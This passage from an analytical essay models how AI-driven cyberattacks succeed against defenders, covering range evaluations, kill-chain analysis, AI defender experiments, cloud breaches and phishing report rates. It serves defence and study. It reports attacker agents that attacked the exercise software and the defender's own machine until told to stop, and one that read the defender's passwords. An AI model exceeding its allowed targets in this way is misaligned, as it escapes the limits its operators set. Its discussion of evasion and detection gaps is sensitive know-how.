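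Even on the same network, twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times out of 12 about one time in 20, because 0.78 to the twelfth power is about 0.05. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is therefore 78%. For the 11 completed runs of GPT-6 Astra, it is 76%. By the same arithmetic, a model that failed all 12 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 22%, which would be plenty for an attacker who could retry without consequence. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore show that it was much less reliable than the Astra models, but not that it could never have solved the range.

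All of these runs also took place on one network. Twelve more runs would narrow the uncertainty about Zero Energy but reveal little about a different company's network, where the weak points may be harder to find. To learn how often the model beats hardened networks in general, AISI would have to test it on many of them.

### When nearly every attempt succeeds

As the success rate p rises, the attacker fails less often, so the defender has fewer failures to act on and a limit on retries protects the target less. The next table applies the stopping formula to an attacker with the resources for ten live attempts. The first two rows use the success rates of the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and the third uses the lower limit for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

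| Success probability (p) | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 97% | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| 0.60 | over 99.9% | 94% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.78 | over 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 78% |

Shutting the attacker out after every failure lowers the chance of a breach by 67 percentage points when p is 0.3, but by only 22 points when p is 0.78. If the model really does succeed every time, the policy has no effect. A defender facing such an attacker has to lower p itself, by hardening the network further or interrupting the attack before it succeeds.

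The cost per success does not reflect this difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve cost $168, not far below the average of $224 per success on Irregular's challenge, which had a 1.7% success rate. But an attacker with only one live attempt would almost always fail at Irregular's challenge. On Zero Energy, the attacker would fail at most about 22% of the time if the lower limit on the success rate carried over to the real target.

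### Solved at least once and solved on average

Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra also includes Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 short, well-defined tasks. The model solved 20 of them (91%) at least once. It also solved 9 in 10 of the long attack scenarios in a suite called CyScenarioBench at least once. That is a fairer comparison than its 59% average on CyScenarioBench, because comparing the 91% with an average would mix the difficulty of the tasks with the effect of retrying.

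An attacker facing a scenario picked at random from that suite has a 59% chance of success with one attempt, and about 90% with many attempts if failures have no consequences. Between these extremes, the chance depends on how the successes are spread across the scenarios. If Irregular ran every scenario equally often and the nine solved scenarios were equally hard, each would have a success rate of about 66%. With d = 0.5, the attacker's overall chance would then be 71%. If the nine differ in difficulty, the chance is lower and could be close to 59%, because retries help little on scenarios that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

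The two measures also show different amounts of progress. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of scenarios solved at least once rose from 64% to 90%, while the average success rate more than doubled from 27%. The sets of scenarios differed slightly, but one would expect this pattern, because once a model can solve most tasks occasionally, further progress appears mainly as greater reliability. That reliability matters most to attackers who need to avoid failure.

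Irregular's third suite, FrontierCyber, shows how much a model's results can vary between targets. It consists of 226 separate challenges on real software and hardware and, like Zero Energy, has no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular says that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record on Zero Energy. The two results are compatible because "hardened" covers a wide range of protection, but applying the Zero Energy success rate to all well-protected systems would overestimate the model's abilities.

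### Failures inside a run

The stopping formula treats a whole run as one attempt and applies d only after the run has failed. But a run on Zero Energy typically lasted most of a day and included wrong moves. Constantin reports that AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. Experiments often fail, but on an undefended range the model can learn from these failures and carry on, so a run's success rate already includes the benefit of many retries that no defender could interrupt.

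On a network where defenders respond during the attack, any of these smaller failures could lead to discovery. Suppose a defender has a 2% chance of ending the intrusion at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones. An attacker who would otherwise have finished would then get through all 32 only 52% of the time. A success rate of 60% on the undefended range would fall to 31% on the defended one, about the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview achieved without opposition.

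Speed also matters more on a defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on the undefended range, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively. Assuming a defender has a 5% chance of finding and removing the intruder in each hour, an attack that takes 15.4 hours escapes removal 45% of the time, while one that takes 42.6 hours escapes only 11% of the time. The two models' success rates could therefore differ by a factor of four on a defended range. Actual runs vary around the median, but the comparison shows why an assessor should record how long a successful attack took as well as whether it succeeded.

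The models might also behave differently if detection had consequences. On The Last Ones they had no reason to avoid setting off alerts. A model instructed to be careful might set off fewer, but it might also work more slowly or give up routes that it would otherwise have used. One of Irregular's results suggests that the ability to avoid detection has improved more slowly than other skills. In the Atomic Challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Evasion category it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Since GPT-6 Astra never failed in the other two categories, both of the challenges that it never solved must have been in Evasion.

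If this pattern holds more widely, p on undefended ranges has been rising faster than the ability to go unnoticed. The gap between undefended and defended success rates would then be growing, and forecasts that extend the trend from The Last Ones to Zero Energy would overstate progress against well-monitored networks. However, two scores from one set of 22 tasks are weak evidence for this, and only tests with active defenders can measure the gap directly.

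But d does not depend only on the attacker's skill. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a red team, which attacks organisations with their permission to test their security. In work CISA published in August 2026, the team used the same methods against two organisations at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded to the attack.

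Testing the red team alone could not have predicted that difference. To estimate d for a particular organisation, an assessor has to study how that organisation reacts to alerts. A quick reaction does not always end an attack. CISA's team later took control of the central Windows system at both organisations, even though one had disconnected its machines within minutes.

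## Networks that learn from failed intrusions

The two organisations CISA's red team attacked differed in how they reacted during the attack. A failed attack can also help a defender later, if someone works out the attacker's methods and watches for any part of them to reappear. The attacker may still be able to reach the target as often as before, but the old methods no longer work there.

### Three emails in March 2009

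Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three employees of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, divided an intrusion into seven phases in their well-known paper *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. The attacker researches the target, packages an exploit with a malicious program, delivers the package, triggers the exploit, installs the program, takes control of it from outside, and finally pursues the original goal, usually stealing data. They named this sequence the *intrusion kill chain*. Every phase has to work, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt.

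On 3 March 2009, Lockheed Martin's incident response team detected a suspicious attachment in an email about an aerospace conference. The email appeared to come from a real employee of the institute holding the conference, and it went to five people who had all received similar emails before. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced on 19 February but did not fix until 10 March, so the company could not yet have patched it. Opening the file would have installed a *backdoor*, a program that gives an outsider continuing access, while showing the reader a harmless form. The analysts found the same form on the institute's website, a clue to how the attackers had prepared.

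The attackers stole nothing, but the file contained the tools they would have used next. The team took it apart and learned how the attackers encrypted their hidden files, what the installer and backdoor looked like, and which server the backdoor would contact for commands.

A second email arrived the next day from the same sender's address. It went to different people, was about a missile defence conference, and came through a different internet address. The exploit, installer and control server were the same, so the attempt could be blocked, and the team now had another internet address to watch for.

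The third attempt, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients and the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". The attached PowerPoint file exploited a *zero-day*, a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and fixed it on 12 May.

| Feature | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients, subject and harmless document | first set | new | new |
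| Sender's email address | A | A | B |
| Internet address used to send the email | A | B | B |
| Flaw exploited | known PDF flaw | same | unknown PowerPoint flaw |
| Encryption of the hidden files | key 1 | key 1 | same method, key 2 |
| Installer and backdoor | A | A | A |
| Control server | A | A | A |

The attackers had replaced the part that was probably hardest to obtain, but the team still stopped the attack at delivery, without knowing about the flaw. The email came through the internet address used in the second attempt, and the installer, backdoor and control server had not changed since the first. The team would not have had that address on its list if it had discarded the second email as a repeat.

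Hutchins and colleagues therefore want defenders to study blocked attempts as carefully as successful ones. If a filter blocks an email because of a known address and nobody analyzes the attachment, a new exploit inside it may go unnoticed. The attacker has then lost only one email and can deliver the same exploit by another route.

One case cannot show how often this works. The three authors chose an example in which their team succeeded, and they could describe only the attempts the team had noticed. An attempt that shared nothing with the others might have escaped detection, and even if the analysts had caught it, they would have had no reason to connect it to the same attackers.

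### Attempts that share a tool fail together

The Lockheed Martin emails were not independent attempts. Once the defender understood the backdoor and the control server, every later attempt that relied on them was likely to fail, whatever else the attackers changed.

The stopping formula still works here if d is redefined as the chance that a failure leads the defender to recognise the attacker's toolkit. Recognition ends the toolkit's usefulness but not the attacker's access to the target. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.5, an attacker with a single toolkit and unlimited attempts succeeds 18% of the time. A second toolkit that shares nothing with the first raises this to 33%, and four such toolkits raise it to 55%. Each toolkit lasts for fewer than two attempts on average, so the number of emails an attacker can send hardly matters, and an assessor should ask how many separate toolkits the attacker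 can obtain.

An attacker who replaces most of a toolkit may still be blocked. For example, a defender might know seven of its features and block any attempt that contains one of them. If the attacker has a 90% chance of changing each feature, independently of the rest, all seven will change only 48% of the time. If the attacker always changes six but has only a 10% chance of changing the seventh, the chance of getting past the defender falls to 10%. That chance can't be higher than the chance of changing the feature the attacker is least likely to replace.

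According to Hutchins and colleagues, attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions economical, so every repeated attempt is a liability. They conclude that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. This may be true of an organisation with a skilled team that examines every attempt, but few organisations have such a team.

Unrelated attackers can also share tools. During 2026, many adopted ready-made *frameworks*, software packages that let an AI agent plan and carry out an intrusion. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on dealing with attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned in November of automated attacks using five named tools, including ARTEX and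 CyberStrikeAI.

CyberStrikeAI was meant for testing systems with their owners' permission. The Chinese security company ThreatBook acquired it in September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version two months later because attackers were abusing it. By then, developers had made more than 1,300 copies on the software-sharing site GitHub, and some are still available, so the withdrawal will not stop determined attackers from using the tool. Most copies probably still behave much like the original, so a defender who has learned to recognise one group's use of CyberStrikeAI may recognise another group's on its first attempt, before that group has failed at anything.

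### What AI can change cheaply

Hutchins and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence a defender can look for. *Atomic* indicators are single facts, such as an internet address. *Computed* indicators come from a calculation on the attacker's data, such as the hash of a file, which changes completely if the file changes at all. *Behavioural* indicators describe a pattern of actions, such as an intruder first installing a simple backdoor, then replacing it with a different one after gaining access.

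AI makes the first two kinds less dependable. Italy's incident response team said that agents in recent campaigns adapted their components and wrote malicious code during the attack to get past defences on the victims' machines, according to The Hacker News. Lockheed Martin's analysts saw an identical installer three times in three weeks, but a defender today can't count on that kind of repetition.

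Attackers' habits appear to change less than their code. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) found that AI agents in the campaigns it tracked used standard tools and left distinct traces. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) refers to fingerprints that McCarthy, Ramati and their colleagues at the security company Wiz found repeatedly across cases. In a cloud intrusion described in Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, the attackers kept changing their internet address and moved through 19 identities, but their scripts contained invented details of the sort AI models produce when they lack information.

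This makes sense if the variation comes from one model working inside one framework. Such an agent can rewrite a program a hundred times with very little effort, but it may go about each intrusion in much the same way. Stealing working login details and keeping infrastructure running for as long as an intrusion lasts are also hard. A new exploit used to be among the hardest things for an attacker to get. Exploits are getting easier to develop, as Anthropic's searches for flaws showed, but in March 2009 a new exploit was not enough by itself.

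Behavioural indicators can also cause problems for the defender, because administrators use many of the same standard tools as attackers and a company's own AI agents also work very fast. A rule broad enough to catch every variation of an attack may also flag a lot of legitimate work. Hutchins and colleagues warned that analysts who lose track of where an indicator came from may apply it to harmless activity.

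An attack can also be recognisable and still go unnoticed. McCarthy and Ramati describe AI-run attacks as noisy, yet they reported "explosive growth" in successful ones during the three weeks before their article appeared. The ease of varying attacks therefore only partly explains these successes, and many of the victims may not have been looking for intrusions.

### Decoys and the Black Hat network

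In TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (August 2026), James Pope, who leads security monitoring in the network operations centre at the Black Hat security conferences, described AI agents that scanned everything and moved on to something else whenever an approach failed. Neil Wyler, the centre's senior network operations lead, said the best defence at the moment was that the agents "trip every wire". Staff can also tell from the agents' speed that they are dealing with a machine.

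Some tripwires are decoys. A *honeypot* is a computer or service that exists only to attract intruders, and a *canary* is a planted file or password that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Legitimate users have no reason to touch either one, so decoys cause few false alarms, which makes them a good complement to behavioural rules.

Decoys work especially well against an attacker who tries everything. For example, an agent might find five passwords, one real and four planted, and be unable to tell them apart. If it tries them in random order and staff remove it as soon as a planted one triggers an alarm, it has a 20% chance of reaching the real one before it is removed. With r real passwords and h planted ones, the chance is r / (r + h). The agent's chance in the example rises to 39% if staff respond to only half of the alarms, and to 100% if they never respond.

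A decoy can also give the defender something like the private trials that attackers have. In December 2026 Amazon described an AI agent that attacked one of its honeypots, a fake version of a server that connects AI models to other software. Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* that the agent picked out a tool offering login details within 348 milliseconds of reading the list of tools, and tested the fake details within ten seconds. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds. Amazon could study the attack without risking customer data, and can use what it learned to protect real systems.

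The Black Hat staff can only describe agents that they noticed, so their experience is better evidence that noisy agents are common than that quiet ones are rare. TechTarget also reports that researchers at the software company ServiceNow have observed a Chinese group, which the article treats as a state actor, running agents that attract much less attention. Most companies also do not have a room full of experienced people watching their network for attacks.

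### AI defenders on simulated networks

Few companies can afford such a team, but more might be able to run an AI defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared an AI attacker's results on simulated networks with and without an AI agent defending them. Most of the researchers work for the security company Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which sells exercises on simulated networks.

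The attacker in every comparison was an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The defender ran either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The defender could change passwords, stop suspicious programs, isolate machines and add firewall rules, which control the connections a machine accepts.

The first experiments used two networks from a free collection called MHBench. The attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags, one per machine. The researchers tried three arrangements for the defence: an agent on one important machine, a separate agent on every machine, and a single agent with full control of all the machines.

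| Defence | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

Protecting one machine achieved little because the attacker went in through another with the same flaw. The smaller network had two vulnerable web servers and the larger one had ten. One defended run on the larger network ended with 21 flags, one more than without a defender, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance.

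The two broader defences stopped the attacker completely, and the cheapest, a single Opus agent in charge of all 30 machines, cost $1.31. But they succeeded mostly by lowering p. The defenders closed off the machines before the attacker could get in, and on the larger network they made every server unreachable. The researchers scored the runs by the number of flags taken, so a defender lost no points for shutting out legitimate users. A company whose customers need to reach its web servers could not defend them this way for long.

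The second set of experiments used two larger and more realistic exercises from CYBER RANGES. One simulated a technology company's network, and the other simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency and included malware left by an earlier intruder. The defender received a map of the network, administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring systems, while the attacker had to discover the internal network.

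| Network | Defender | Machines compromised | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | none | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and agency | none | 16, one more than the planned 15 | about 48 h over several sessions |
| Healthcare provider and agency | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
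| Healthcare provider and agency | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

The better defences reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give this range for defenders in general when they summarise their results, but it does not hold for the agents that protected a single machine or for alias2-mini at the technology company.

The two zeros are also less impressive than they look, because the defended runs lasted less than seven hours. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours to take over the healthcare provider and the agency. In the first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes, it compromised only three machines, compared with none in the defended runs. More time might not have helped the attacker, since the researchers ended the defended runs because it had stopped making progress, but they ran each combination only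 once.

#### What the head start was worth

In all four defended runs on these larger networks, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. At the healthcare provider and the agency, the Opus defender used the time to remove the old malware and tighten the external firewalls. It detected the attacker 32 minutes after the attack began, and 16 minutes later it had blocked the attacker's address throughout the network's outer defences. The attacker spent the next six hours looking for a way around the block and did not find one.

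Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the head start critical, but they had no run without one on the same network for comparison. The technology company's defender had the same 30 minutes and still failed to protect it. On the MHBench networks, the defenders worked at the same time as the attacker and still won, because they finished their initial hardening in 3 to 15 minutes, while an attacker on an undefended network needed 22 to 29 minutes to take its first flag. The defender has to close a route before the attacker uses it, and a head start helps only if the defender uses that time to close the right route.

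The alias2-mini defender did not detect the attack in its 30 minutes. At the healthcare provider and the agency, it put firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the networks' firewalls, and monitored a part of the network that the attacker never reached. The attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. Both defenders have a zero in the table, but only Opus shut an intruder out. With alias2-mini, p was low from the start and the defender contributed little.

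A real company has usually had years to prepare instead of half an hour. But it does not know when an attack will begin, and its staff have other work to do.

#### The defenders' own mistakes

At the technology company, the attacker's original route relied entirely on default or reused passwords and legitimate administrative tools. The Opus defender sensibly changed the passwords of all the company's ordinary accounts, but it did not change the factory-set passwords on the monitoring systems. The attacker logged in to those systems and found one of the new passwords in a record of the commands the defender had used to change them. The attacker then used that password to take over the central system that manages the company's accounts.

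By then, the defender had recorded 6,192 failed login attempts and blocked the attacker's address. This closed one route but did not end the intrusion, because the attacker had another. An assessor who counted each failed login as a chance to stop the attack would have greatly overestimated the defence.

The defender still delayed the attack, which took nearly three times as long as it had without one. If human staff also had a 5% chance of finding and removing the intruder each hour, the delay would reduce the attacker's chance of finishing undisturbed from 81% to 54%.

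The smaller model noticed the attacker at the technology company after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus, and removed malware Opus had left in place. But it changed no passwords, and in the fourth hour it altered the login settings on its own machine and permanently locked itself out. Faster detection made almost no difference to the result because the response left the attacker's route open. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had written the defenders' instructions for Opus and did not adapt them for alias2-mini, so better instructions might have prevented some of these errors.

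In an earlier trial, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including administrators' passwords, from a computer that the two agents shared. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. When defenders blocked the intended targets, attackers widened their search and also began attacking the software running the exercise and the defender's own machine, until the researchers told them not to. On a real network, an AI defender's passwords and logs need as much protection as anything else.

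The attacker in these experiments was probably easier to detect than a skilled intruder would be. Although instructed to be stealthy, it set off many alerts, much like the agents at Black Hat. It also used the same four standard tools in every experiment. The researchers say their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks.

They expect tests like this to remain difficult as AI improves, because attackers and defenders will both benefit from better models. But the two sides may not benefit equally. At the technology company, the defender did most things right but lost because it overlooked a few passwords. The attacker failed thousands of times and needed only one route that worked.

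### A cloud intrusion that lasted 16 days

The simulated intrusions lasted for hours. *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, published in November 2026 by Elastic Security Labs, part of the security company Elastic, describes a real one that lasted 16 days. It was carried out with CyberStrikeAI against customers' accounts on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and involved eight identities (users or programs with their own permissions) in four accounts. An *API call* is a request that a program sends to AWS, for example to list the files in an account.

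The 56 calls in the title came about 2.5 milliseconds apart, so the whole burst lasted 141 milliseconds. Nobody can read an alert that quickly, so only an automatic rule that was already in place could have interrupted it. But the burst took up only about a ten-millionth of the 16-day operation, which left people plenty of time to remove the intruder if someone knew there was something to look for.

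The intrusion left evidence in CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs such calls, and Elastic worked from those records. To estimate d from a case like this, an assessor needs to know which calls AWS refused, when the first refusal raised an alert, and when somebody first acted on it. The assessor cannot work these out from the length of the operation or the number of calls. Sixteen days might mean that nobody looked at the log, which would point to a d near zero. It might also mean that staff removed one identity after another while the attacker kept finding new ones, in which case each response worked, but only against one identity.

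The chance d that a single failure gets the attacker removed in time is roughly the chance that the system logs it, times the chance that a person or program picks it out of the log, times the chance that the response is effective. If the system logs every failure, monitoring picks out a fifth of them, and a quarter of those lead to an effective response, d is 5%. A patient attacker with p = 0.1 then succeeds 69% of the time. Doubling the share of effective responses lowers this to 53%, while more logging would not help because the system already logs every failure.

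A fast attacker can also keep trying while the defender is still reacting, so the number of attempts depends more on how soon the defender responds than on whether the defender responds at all. For example, an attacker might make 20 attempts an hour, each with a 1% chance of success, against a defender who always shuts the attacker out after the first failure but needs two hours to do so. The stopping formula with d = 1 gives the attacker a 1% chance, but the attacker makes about 40 more attempts before the lockout and succeeds about 34% of the time. If the defender needs only six minutes, the attacker makes two more attempts and the chance is 3%.

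AI-assisted attackers leave little time for this. The cloud breach Hackread described took eight minutes, and the agent in Amazon's honeypot finished in under 13 minutes. CISA's red team attacked two organisations, and the quicker one disconnected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, which would have been soon enough to interrupt only some attacks this fast.

Defenders who block individual requests still need to remove the intruder. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) describes another set of intrusions, in which attackers reached secrets used in companies' production systems even though AWS had blocked some of their calls. Gaps in the CloudTrail records made the attacks harder to detect. Blocking a call protected only the resource it targeted, and the attackers could still request others.

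Logs that nobody reads in time can still help against the next attempt. Elastic used the record of the 16-day intrusion to write two detection rules. These came too late for the owners of the four accounts, but other organisations can apply them before the same tool reaches their own accounts.

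## Phishing a whole organisation

A *phishing* message tries to trick someone into clicking a link, opening a file or typing in a password. When it fails, it is usually because the recipient deletes it or never opens it, and the security team usually doesn't know that it arrived. A refused AWS API call at least leaves a line in a log. An attacker who sends a phishing message to each of fifty employees makes fifty attempts on the same organisation at about the same time, and may need only one to work.

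AI models have made personalised phishing emails almost free to write. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) had several small models look up university staff on the web and write a personal email to each. An email took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.03. A researcher doing the same work by hand needed seven minutes per email.

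Finding out which email works is harder, because only the recipients' responses can show it. People with a lot of information online clicked about half as often as the others, even though the model had more to work with. Czybik and colleagues also had a model draft three general emails and picked the most convincing, which did no better than a password-reset email modelled on the university's earlier training exercises.

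A recipient can act on the message, ignore it or report it. If they act, the attacker gets a password or at least a click. If they ignore it, the attacker loses that one chance but keeps the others. Only a report warns the organisation, which can then delete the copies in other inboxes and block the link. Some people click first and report afterwards.

### Fifteen months at one company

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of one company from July 2019 to October 2020. The company employs more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. It sent each participant eight test emails at random times and added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages.

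Employees clicked on 5.7% of the 117,864 test emails, and in 4.1% of cases they did something more dangerous, such as entering a password. They reported 9.4% of the test emails. About 29% of participants reported at least one email of any kind during the 15 months, and the reporting rate did not decline. Office workers who used computers all day reported 22% of their test emails, compared with 7.6% for staff who mostly used a single specialised program, such as the one at a shop counter.

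Above each test email, two thirds of the participants saw a warning that it looked suspicious. They clicked on about 3.5% of the emails, while participants who saw no warning clicked on about 10%. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion worked no better than a short one.

About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these figures, Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people at a company, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them within five minutes "with high probability". That is true if 25 people report it, when the chance of a report within five minutes is 93%. With eight reports, the chance is 57% within five minutes and at least 94% within half an hour.

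The researchers found that reports were 68% accurate on average, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. These percentages appear to include the company's own test emails, which made up about 60% of all reports. Of the 7,191 reported emails that were not tests, about half were harmless, a third were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 18% were malicious. A security team that receives a single report therefore has good reason to check it before deleting anything.

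At this company, an automatic system did most of the checking. It examined reported emails more slowly and strictly than the ordinary filter could, and staff had to decide only about 1.5 cases a day. In the last five months, employees reported emails from 252 real phishing campaigns, which totalled 28,830 emails, an average of 114 each. Nobody knows how many campaigns went unreported.

### The first victim and the first report

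Suppose an attacker emails 50 employees, and each has a 10% chance of acting on the message and a 10% chance of reporting it. These rates are close to what Lain and colleagues measured for people who saw no warning. The chance that at least one person acts is 99.5%, and so is the chance that at least one person reports. The chance that both happen is 99.0%, so the result depends on which comes first and how quickly the security team withdraws the message.

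If the team withdraws it the moment the first report arrives, and people act and report equally quickly, the attacker's chance is 50%. In general, with n recipients who each act with probability p and report with probability r, the chance that somebody acts before anybody reports is

p / (p + r) × (1 − (1 − p − r)^n).

This is the stopping formula with d equal to r / (1 − p), the chance that a recipient who does not act will report. With 50 recipients the second factor is practically 1, so the result depends only on the ratio of p to r.

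But withdrawing a message takes time. Suppose one person acts on it and one person reports it every 15 minutes on average, which is roughly how fast five reports would start to come in at the company Lain and colleagues studied. The attacker fails only if someone reports the message before anyone acts on it and nobody acts during the delay that follows. If the delay is t minutes, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − ½e^(−t/15).

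| Delay between first report and withdrawal | Chance that someone acts in time | Average number who act | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 minutes | 64% | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| 15 minutes | 82% | 2 | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 93% | 3 | 26 |
| Never withdrawn | 99.5% | 5 | 50 |

A team that takes half an hour to withdraw the message still spares about two of the five people who would otherwise have acted on it, but it rarely prevents the first success. Because so many reports are false alarms, the team might prefer to wait for a second one. Even if it then withdrew the message instantly, waiting would raise the attacker's chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%, since the attack would fail only if the first two people to react both reported it. Hiding the message after the first report and restoring it if it proves harmless may be better, though this would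 delay some genuine email.

Delays matter more in a larger organisation. With 500 recipients instead of 50, actions and reports both arrive ten times as fast. The attacker's chance is still 50% if the team withdraws the message instantly, but a five-minute delay raises it to 98%. A company with thousands of employees can hardly rely on a person to read the first report and decide what to do.

A report made after the first click can still help, because the team can reset the victim's password before the attacker gets far. Victims sometimes make these reports themselves. In the group that received no training page after a mistake, 6% of those who took the dangerous action reported the email immediately afterwards.

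### Click rates and report rates elsewhere

How often employees act on a phishing email rather than report it varies a good deal between organisations. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 employees received between 2016 and 2020. The employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%. At those rates, if emails were withdrawn as soon as anyone reported them, an attacker would get a click before the first report about 69% of the time. But employees entered login details in only 3.0% of the cases where the test asked for them, so an attacker who needed a password would get one before the first report about 35% of the time.

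The most widely read figures on phishing come from Verizon, an American telecoms company that gathers data from almost a hundred contributors each year. In its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches. The median click rate in simulated email campaigns was 1.4%, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). DomainTools (2025), citing Verizon's previous edition, gives a base rate of 5% for reporting phishing emails and a rate of about 21% among recently trained people.

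The table applies p / (p + r) to all of these, which assumes that the mailing is large, that withdrawal is instant, and that those who report do so as quickly as others act.

| Source and measure | Acted | Reported | Chance that an action comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, clicks | 5.7% | 9.4% | 38% |
| Lain and colleagues, dangerous actions | 4.1% | 9.4% | 31% |
| *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, clicks | 12.5% | 5.6% | 69% |
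| *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, login details entered | 3.0% | 5.6% | 35% |
| Verizon, base reporting rate | 1.4% | 5% | 22% |
| Verizon, reporting after recent training | 1.4% | 21% | 6% |

The Verizon rows combine click rates from one edition with report rates from another, so they are only a rough guide, but they show why a low click rate gives little protection by itself. At 1.4%, a mailing to a thousand people would produce 14 clicks on average if nobody reported it.

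People who fall for a phishing email may also act faster than others report it. NINJIO's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigation Report* (2026) gives a median of less than 60 seconds from phishing email to entered password. That figure seems to come from Verizon's 2024 edition, which measured the time from when the person opened the email, not from when it arrived. Much of the delay Lain and colleagues measured was probably time before people looked at the message, which would slow victims and reporters alike. But if reporters also need a few minutes to think, the percentages in the table are too low.

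Reporting may be easier to improve than clicking. In the Zurich study, half of the participants were sent to a training page if they fell for a test email. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. In a later questionnaire, some of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. But employees who received confirmation when they reported a malicious email went on to report more. The rise in reporting from 5% to 21% in Verizon's figures also suggests that it can be improved, although recently trained staff may lose the habit.

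Phone calls and text messages are harder to withdraw than emails. Once a caller has hung up, there is nothing to delete from anyone else's inbox, so reporting the call helps only if somebody warns the colleagues who might be called next. Verizon found a median click rate of 2% for simulations on these channels, though from only 35 campaigns. Ucar (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that Verizon distinguishes phishing, where the attacker sends a message and waits, from *pretexting*, where the attacker manipulates someone in a live conversation. Ucar's company, Keepnet, supplied some of the data, including the shares of employees who fell for a simulation, reported it and ignored it. An assessor needs all three numbers, but the summary of Verizon's report only compares click rates.

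### Experiments with AI-written emails

Researchers testing AI-written phishing have given even less attention to reporting. The best-known experiment, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), tested *spear phishing*, in which each message is tailored to its recipient. It divided 101 volunteers into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails produced with some human help. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same rates.

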